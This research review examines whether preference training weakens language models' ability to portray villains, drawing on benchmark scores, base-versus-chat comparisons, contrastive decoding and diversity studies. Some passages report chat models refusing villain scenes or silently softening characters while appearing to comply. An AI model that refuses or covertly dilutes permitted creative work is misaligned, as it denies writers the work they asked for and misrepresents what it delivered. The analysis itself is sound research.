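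This is the closest published test of whether post-training makes models worse at playing villains. The checkpoints come from one line of training and played the same characters in the same chat format, with the same judge. The timing also fits earlier findings that DPO suppresses an "Evil" trait in Olmo 3 and makes its stories more alike.

This evidence still comes from a single model, and the published significance tests cover only whether each gap differs from zero, not whether the two gaps differ from each other. The scoring also mixes characters, because a scene can count as immoral even if one person in it is decent. Most of the models in the study ran at temperature 0, so their results show only the villain each model writes by default, not the others it could write.

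The published scores don't include the base model, so they are compatible with three different accounts of what SFT and DPO did. If the base model scored about 13 for fidelity to immoral characters under a framing that suits it, SFT caused none of the loss and DPO caused all of it. If it scored 25, more of the loss happened at SFT than at DPO. If it scored 5, SFT taught the model to play villains and DPO undid most of that gain, leaving the chat model no worse than its base.

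Adding that arm takes some care, because a base model can't simply follow instructions to play a part for 18 turns. A researcher could write the scene as a play script and give it to both the base model and the SFT checkpoint, so that at least one comparison between them uses the same format.

### Decisions by characters in 2026 models

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on what characters do, not only on how they sound. The researchers took 20 recent English short stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, stopped each one a little past the middle, and let a chat model play the main characters from there. They tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. At each choice with consequences, they compared the character's action with what the same model did without the character's persona (traits, motives and relationships).

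In about three out of four decisions, the action the model chose without the persona already fit the persona. The persona kept the character within its range and changed how forcefully it acted in only 7% to 18% of decisions, depending on the model. A character can therefore look faithful mostly because its profile matches what the model would have done anyway.

Zhang and colleagues found that characters' descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to their behaviour. One character, Isolde, has a persona that puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview during the story and received full marks for her traits. But when the plot called for a forceful act, she backed down, as did the model without her persona. Across all the characters, interview scores were almost unrelated to how often the persona changed a decision. Asking Nora whether she hates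 her brother would therefore be a bad substitute for watching what she does with the pen.

Zhang and colleagues rated each action on a five-step scale. The top step, crossing a line, covers force, threats, coercion, theft and deception.

| The persona calls for the character to | Model without persona does so | Character does so | Character does something weaker | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
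| Cross a line | 66% | 80% | 20% | 17.5% |
| Oppose | 70% | 85% | 8% | 18.3% |
| Press | 80% | 86% | 3% | 52.9% |
| Hold | 66% | 69% | 3% | 6.8% |
| Yield | 59% | 67% | 0% | 4.5% |

They conclude that the model limits how far a character will go, because characters choose a weaker action than called for most often when the call is to cross a line. The scale exaggerates this pattern. Crossing a line is the strongest action on it, so every miss there counts as weaker, while no miss on "yield" can. When misses in both directions are counted, characters failed to cross a line 20% of the time, to yield 33% of the time and to hold 31% of the time. The model's choices without a persona are better evidence of caution. It chose a weaker action than the persona called for in about one decision in six, and a stronger one in about one in ten.

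The 2026 models seem to portray wrongdoing more readily than the villain benchmark might suggest. Five of the six carried out 79% to 87% of the transgressions their personas called for, and GPT-5.5 carried out 64%. These figures may overstate the models' performance because they exclude the 17% to 34% of characters who failed the interviews. The top step also groups threats with deception, so if Maeve threatened Erawan instead of using deceit, she would still count as having crossed a line.

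The action generated without a persona can't substitute for a base model's action, because it comes from the same chat model, which is still given the character's name, memories and story so far. This context probably explains why the action is so often immoral, since a character who has lied for ten scenes is likely to lie again.

The replayed stories were flatter than the originals. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 human authors resolved their central conflict. A schemer who stays in character but never makes the decisive move is still a weak villain. In one script, a secretary can save her cousin by accepting a deal. The author has her accept, but under all six models she has neither accepted nor refused by the end.

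*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger tendency towards good behaviour in 17 chat models. It used dilemmas in which one option served a value belonging to the role, such as profit, and the other served an ethical value, such as obeying the law. GPT-5.1 chose the role's value in 25% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 13%, while GPT-4.1 did so in 59%. Making the dilemmas harder changed the results little.

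Most of these roles were ordinary jobs and hobbies, though, and GPT-4o had written each role's value to oppose the ethical one. A trade compliance officer who reports a violation even though this delays a shipment is arguably in character. The low percentages are good evidence that the models prefer ethical choices, but weaker evidence that they role-play badly.

Chat models may also gradually stop playing a villain in long conversations. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven chat models keep up a persona for over 100 rounds of dialogue, and the characters gradually came to resemble the model with no persona. The effect was stronger when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. Zhang and colleagues found no such effect in their interviews, perhaps because their characters stayed inside a story and were never asked for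 practical help.

### Disagreeable personas in base and chat models

The nearest thing to a base-model test of unpleasant characters is *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't involve fiction. The researchers gave models personality traits and had them answer interview questions, write an essay and write a social media post. For the disagreeable persona, the essay was about a housemate who has repainted the writer's bedroom without asking, to use up leftover paint. GPT-4o scored each sentence for the trait.

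The study includes two matched pairs, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the share of sentences that fitted the persona.

| Model | Persona | Interview | Essay | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | Agreeable | 65% | 68% | 44% |
| | Disagreeable | 46% | 13% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | Agreeable | 98% | 66% | 95% |
| | Disagreeable | 97% | 84% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B, base | Agreeable | 57% | 39% | 57% |
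| | Disagreeable | 48% | 36% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | Agreeable | 97% | 86% | 97% |
| | Disagreeable | 73% | 58% | 48% |

Both chat models expressed disagreeableness better than their base models did on all three tasks. The gap between the agreeable and disagreeable personas changed less consistently. Mistral's gap widened on every task because its agreeable persona improved more than its disagreeable one. Llama's gap widened in the posts, nearly closed in the interviews, and reversed in the essays.

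Base models may still be able to write disagreeable people, because this test gave them bare instructions such as "You are a disagreeable person", which suit a chat model. Only 50% to 61% of their sentences revealed enough about personality for the judge to score. A base model that has stopped following the task can't express any persona well, which is why even its agreeable persona did poorly. The results might be quite different with a story opening about the housemate and the paint.

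Shin and colleagues found that finished chat models scored low when playing personas with several traits that people tend not to admire, including carelessness and closed-mindedness. In social media posts, only 15% of GPT-4o's sentences fitted its careless persona, while 98% fitted its conscientious one. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences favoured desirable traits. That is plausible, but models also did badly with neutral personas, such as someone neither open nor closed-minded, so vagueness seems to be a separate problem.

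In fiction, the closest evidence from base models is the count of hostile sentences in Olmo's story continuations, which doesn't measure whether a villain is convincing.

### Whether villains are harder for any model to write

A gap between moral and immoral characters could arise without safety training. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that immoral profiles contain more conflict, manipulation and harm, which may be harder to write regardless of training.

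Rarity can't account for the largest drop in scores, because egoists score half a point lower than paragons despite being slightly more common in the portrayals that Yi and colleagues collected from novels. Villains make up only 2.6% of those portrayals, though, so models might have had less practice with them.

The difficulty of portraying manipulation fits the benchmark results better, because scores fall at exactly the level where manipulative characters become common. But safety training that discourages deception would produce the same pattern, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

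Olmo's checkpoints can partly separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the characters. The characters were as hard to play after DPO as before it, yet fidelity to the immoral ones fell from 13.44 to 7.01 while fidelity to the moral ones rose slightly. Difficulty could explain why the SFT model was already a little worse at immoral characters, and it could have explained a smaller improvement after DPO, but it can't easily explain a decline. If DPO had made the model worse at playing characters in general, fidelity to the moral ones should have fallen too.

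There is therefore fairly good evidence that preference training made this one model's immoral characters less faithful. It is less clear what the training changed, because immoral profiles tend to include both worse motives and more lying, and DPO may have weakened only the lying. Separate scores for kind liars, such as the Nora who has secretly paid her brother's debts, would help distinguish an effect on lying from an effect on motives, but none of these studies reported any.

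## Deciding between unwilling, unable and never able

Adding the missing base model to a villain test will probably produce one of the five results below. A villain is flat if the story makes sense but the villain's motive has faded or turned into something cruder, as when Maeve's scheming turned into shouting.

| Result | What it supports | Main rival explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base convincing, chat refuses | The chat model is unwilling | Something in the scene triggers the refusal, not the character's morals | Put the same villain in a scene with no dangerous content, such as Nora's breakfast |
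| Base convincing, chat complies but is flat | The chat model is unwilling or has lost range | The instruction or the chat template causes the flatness | Give the chat model the raw story prefix |
| Both flat | The model was never able | Poor framing or sampling settings hid the base model's ability | Try other openings and settings, then a stronger base model |
| Base varied but incoherent | Nothing yet about loss, because the variety may be noise | The base model can write the villain, but unreliably | Screen for coherence and draw more samples |
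| Chat flat under its template, convincing on a raw prefix | The chat model is unwilling, and its range is recoverable | The prefix contains so much villainy that the model only has to copy it | End the prefix before the villain's first cruel act |

When a chat model refuses to write a villain, readers have nothing to score, and the researcher can't tell what the model would have written. The model may also have lost character range, which the researcher can find out only from a harmless scene that it agrees to write.

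When both models are flat, the raters' scores for human-written villains show whether their standard is simply too strict.

A base model that writes incoherent villains may still be able to write coherent ones, just as it can solve math problems that it often gets wrong. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the Olmo base model solved a set of school math problems in 56% of single attempts, against 93% for a chat model trained to reason. Given 16 attempts at each problem, every model in the study solved at least 94% of them. Repeated attempts are harder to assess in fiction because someone has to read all 16 stories, whereas a program can pick out the correct answer to a math problem.

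### One set of scores

Suppose readers sort 100 continuations of villain openings from each of three conditions. The last column gives the number of convincing paragons in a separate set of 100. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Refused | Incoherent | Flat villain | Convincing villain | Convincing paragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, raw prefix | 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| Chat, raw prefix | 0 | 8 | 68 | 24 | 61 |
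| Chat, instruction in template | 4 | 1 | 89 | 6 | 78 |

The base model wrote 30 convincing villains, so "never able" is wrong for this pair. Refusals explain little of the difference, because even if all four refused stories had been convincing, the chat model would have written only 10 convincing villains under its template. It mostly complied but wrote flat villains. Its paragons were much better than the base model's, so it had not become worse at characters in general.

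The next test of that result replaced the chat template with a raw prefix, which raised the chat model's convincing villains from 6 to 24. The base model produced 30, so the raw prefix closed 75% of the gap.

But the chat model finishes more of its stories. Among coherent stories that it didn't refuse, the share with a convincing villain is 50% for the base model (30 of 60), 26% for the chat model on the raw prefix (24 of 92) and 6% under the template (6 of 95). By this measure, the raw prefix closes only about 45% of the gap between the templated chat model and the base model. The remaining difference could be lost range or a trained tendency that persists without the template.

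The researcher still has to check whether the chat model was copying villainy from the prefix. If it still writes about 20 convincing villains when the prefix stops before any cruel act, copying can't explain much. If the number drops to 7, copying explains most of the earlier result. Giving the model the instruction as plain text, as in the two-by-two design, would show whether the wording or the template made the villains flat.

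### Silent avoidance

In silent avoidance, a chat model accepts the task but changes the character into an easier or milder one without saying so. Claude Opus 4.1 and GLM-4.6 both agreed to write the scene between Maeve and Erawan, so counting refusals would show no difference between them. The judge used by Yi and colleagues, however, deducted 16 points from Claude Opus 4.1's version and 8 from GLM-4.6's. Erawan's portrayal suffered as well as Maeve's. He is supposed to be paranoid and strategic, but Claude Opus 4.1 had him reveal family history and shove her.

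In the original novel, Maeve tries to seduce Erawan by taking the shapes of other women, and he turns her down. The model's shouting match is more openly hostile than the novel's scene, so a program that measured hostility would miss the avoidance too, and might even give the model's version a higher score for villainy.

Refusals can also fall while a model writes fewer convincing villains. Suppose a developer updates a model and, for every 100 villain stories requested, refusals fall from 20 to 2 while flat villains rise from 50 to 80. The number of convincing villains has then fallen from 30 to 18, although the model looks more willing if only refusals are counted.

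Readers can look for softening in several places in Nora's story. She may lose her motive and explain the form to her brother. She may keep the motive but tear up the form at the last moment. Or the plot may shift her guilt to a crooked banker who turns out to have planned everything. Any of these can make a good story once, but if 15 of the chat model's 20 continuations do one of them and the base model's don't, the chat model is softening her. Refusals should stay out of the fidelity average, because a model that refuses half the time and otherwise writes superb villains could get the same average as one that always writes mediocre ones.

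A flat villain looks the same on the page whether the chat model avoids the character or can no longer write it. Calling it avoidance requires evidence that the same model can write a better villain.

### Why a gap doesn't prove that an ability was erased

Comparing a base model with a chat model measures how often each writes a certain kind of character by default. A chat model can almost stop writing schemers while still being able to write them. The ability is suppressed if some other prompt or sampling method can produce a schemer from the chat model's own weights, and erased if none can.

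The usual goal of preference training gives us reason to expect suppression rather than lost ability. As described earlier, the ideal result multiplies each text's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model makes Nora a schemer in 20% of stories, those stories receive 0.5 less reward than the others, and β is 0.1. The odds that Nora is a schemer are multiplied by exp(−5), or about 0.0067, so the share of stories with a scheming Nora falls from 20% to 0.17%. A researcher who drew 20 samples would see no schemers 97% of the time and might well conclude that the model had lost the ability to write them. But a scheming Nora is still possible under this calculation, and a prompt that called for one could bring her back.

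Real training only approximates this ideal result. It adjusts weights that many abilities share, so it can damage a skill as well as make the model use it less often. Finding that the loss is in the weights doesn't show whether the skill was damaged, because the weights determine how a model responds to every prompt, including those that would get it to write the schemer again.

One convincing villain shows that a chat model can still write them, provided that the prompt did not supply the character's villainous traits. Failures under many different prompts make it more likely that the model has lost the ability, but they cannot prove it.

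### Amplifying what the profile changes

An experiment by Jun and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that chat models can write better villains than they normally do. It used the form of contrastive decoding described earlier, which amplifies the difference between the model's token scores under a full character profile and under a sanitized one. For Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty, the sanitized profile leaves out his goal of running a criminal empire but keeps his exceptional emotional control.

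The new score for each token is

z = z_full + α(z_full − z_sanitized)

where each z is the logarithm of a probability and α, set to 1, controls how strongly the method amplifies the difference. Suppose the word that begins one of Moriarty's lies has a probability of 2% under the full profile and 0.5% under the sanitized one. The method multiplies 2% by the ratio of the two, which is 4, and the word ends up at nearly 8% after rescaling. If the immoral parts of the profile had no effect on the model's predictions, the two sets of scores would match and there would be nothing to amplify.

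The table shows fidelity scores for both models that they tested.

| Model | Characters | Normal decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Moral | 11.39 | 13.91 |
| | Immoral | 6.39 | 14.38 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Moral | 27.12 | 26.22 |
| | Immoral | 15.78 | 24.38 |

Qwen's moral gap disappeared, going from −5.00 to +0.47, and Mistral's shrank from −11.34 to −1.84. The weights stayed the same, so both models must already have had much of the ability to portray these characters.

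Prompting alone had a much smaller effect. An instruction to stay in character raised Qwen's average score across all three measures from 18.88 to 19.70 for immoral characters and lowered it from 24.88 to 23.33 for moral ones. A researcher who tried only that instruction could have mistaken the remaining gap for a lost ability.

Jun and colleagues also ran a safety classifier on what the characters said. For immoral characters, the share of utterances flagged as unsafe rose from 0.30% to 0.69% in Qwen and from 0.22% to 0.50% in Mistral. Both rates more than doubled, but over 99% of the utterances were still unflagged. So most of what the models had been leaving out of their villains was not dangerous, at least when judged one utterance at a time.

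Human raters agreed with the automatic judge that Qwen's immoral characters improved, and their average score rose from 2.69 to 3.25 on a five-point scale. The human score for Mistral's rose only from 3.39 to 3.47, although the automatic judge found a large gain. The human score also covered dialogue quality, which may have made the change look smaller.

The experiment doesn't show that post-training caused the suppression. Contrastive decoding would strengthen any trait that a model underplays, including one that its base model underplayed too. If it raised villain scores much more on a checkpoint from after DPO than on one from before, DPO would be the likely cause.

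### Prompts that bring back variety

Ordinary prompts can also recover variety, though the evidence concerns stories and poems in general. *Verbalized Sampling* tested a prompt that asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. Given the opening words "Without a goodbye", prompting without this request produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. With the request, one story was about an email from an old friend, another about the last star going out and a third about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

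The same paper used a poetry task to measure diversity as a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model went through Tulu 3 post-training. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, but with the new prompt it stayed around 30% at every stage. After DPO, the model retained about 67% of the base model's diversity with the new prompt and 24% with ordinary prompts, so changing the prompt recovered much of the apparent loss.

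Some of the improvement comes from writing several answers together, because the model can make each one different from those before it. Across several chat models, story diversity rose from 22.2% to 29.6% when the prompt asked for a list, and to 34.7% when it also asked for probabilities. On the poems, a third of the base model's diversity was still missing with the prompt. That third may be lost, or it may have consisted partly of broken poems that aren't worth recovering.

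*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that simple rewordings of a prompt raised measured diversity across twelve topics and fifteen models. It argues that the failure of one sampling method doesn't show that only new training can restore variety. It leaves open whether the more varied answers were as good as the less varied ones.

None of these prompts asked for a villain. A model might offer five different plots and still put a repentant thief in all of them, so a villain test has to count motives within the recovered stories.

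### Evidence that something is lost

*Predicting vs. Acting* is still the main evidence on the other side. Li and colleagues found that RLHF-trained chat models predicted text worse than their base models, even after both were trained further on the same text collections.

If the chat models had merely stopped using their predictive ability, the further training should have had a good chance of recovering it. Li and colleagues leave open whether the ability remains hidden in the weights, concluding only that recovering it is "not trivial". The chat models started further behind, and more training might have closed the gap.

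Their other measurements suggest that the narrowing depends on whose text a model is continuing. When continuing their own text, the chat models gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models gave it less than 0.7. When continuing human text, the chat models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. A chat model that continues a human-written villain may therefore start with a fairly wide range of possible continuations and narrow as it writes more. Scoring the first and second halves of each continuation separately would show whether Nora softens as the text goes on.

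Newer work confirms that chat models can be worse predictors but explains it differently. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of base and chat models at predicting over 10,000 of people's decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both models received the same plain text, the base model was still the better predictor five times as often as the chat model, so prompt format can't explain the result.

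The chat models did better where behaviour was simpler. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once, and most of those on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, they won 61 to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on, when players had a history to react to. Shapira and colleagues argue that general forgetting would have made the chat models worse everywhere, so they conclude that the models kept the knowledge and that training changed which behaviour they express.

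Their first point is persuasive, but their conclusion goes further than the data. Training could have erased what a model knew about bluffing and retaliation while improving its knowledge of textbook games, and the scores would look the same. Even when a prompt cast the player as selfish, the base models won 100 of 106 comparisons with the chat models. Bluffing and retaliation are much of what a schemer does, so this is a reason to take selective loss seriously.

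Yang and colleagues gave base models the opening words of an answer in a chat model's style, and the number of plausible next tokens fell sharply. They suggest that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contained. This shows that a base model can be made to act like a chat model, but the villain question depends on whether a chat model can still act like a base model. A chat model could have learned the narrow paths and forgotten the others.

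The later studies make it unlikely that post-training removes a base model's entire range. They don't rule out the loss of particular skills, and none of them tested whether a chat model can sustain a manipulative character over several pages.

### Recoveries that add something new

Some methods restore variety by changing the chat model's weights, which makes them weaker evidence that the chat model still had that variety. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replaced a block of neighbouring layers in each of three chat models with the same layers from its base model. The mixed models wrote more varied stories, poems and jokes with little loss of quality. For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing six layers was enough. The narrowing may be concentrated in part of the network, and the untouched layers can still work with a wider range. But the variety could have come from the base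 model's weights, so the original chat model may not have kept it.

Further training raises the same difficulty. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four chat models on people's survey answers. Before training, three of the four models produced matching pairs of answers more often than pairs of people did, typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as often. With enough training data, all four came close to the human rate. The narrowness is evidently not permanent, but the models may have learned the variety from the new answers. Similarly, a chat model that can write schemers after training on novels full of them may have recovered that ability or gained it for the first time.

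Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the model's and people's matching rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between their distributions. A divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 10 percentage points. The limit is of little use for whole stories, because a divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 6 over 600 tokens. That gives a limit of about 245 percentage points, and two rates can't differ by more than 100.

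The SFT stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo chat model started from a reasoning model that had already lost much of its diversity. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, training on broader data brought back a median of 40% of the lost diversity across 15 tasks. The broader data probably caused this increase, so this too could be relearning.

### A useful baseline but a poor target

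The base model shows how the model wrote before post-training, which isn't a standard for how a good story should be written. If a developer restored half of the conflict that the Olmo model lost in post-training, about 27% of sentences would contain conflict on the *New Yorker* stories, already more than the human authors' 20%.

Aiming for the base model's figure would also reward the wrong kind of villain, because the easiest way to add conflict is to make characters angrier. Claude Opus 4.1 had already made Maeve too angry.

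On premises from the writing forum, a model judge preferred the 7-billion-parameter Olmo chat models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Automatic judges tend to favour polish, but a margin that large probably reflects real faults in the base model's stories. The RL-Zero models, trained without SFT or DPO, kept nearly all of the base model's diversity and won only about half of their comparisons with it.

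In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues suggest training creative assistants with rewards suited to each kind of story instead of one average taste. For villains, a sensible target would be the score that human-written villains get from the same raters, along with the range of motives that several writers give a villain when they start from the same opening. Researchers would still need the base model to show how much of any shortfall appeared during post-training.
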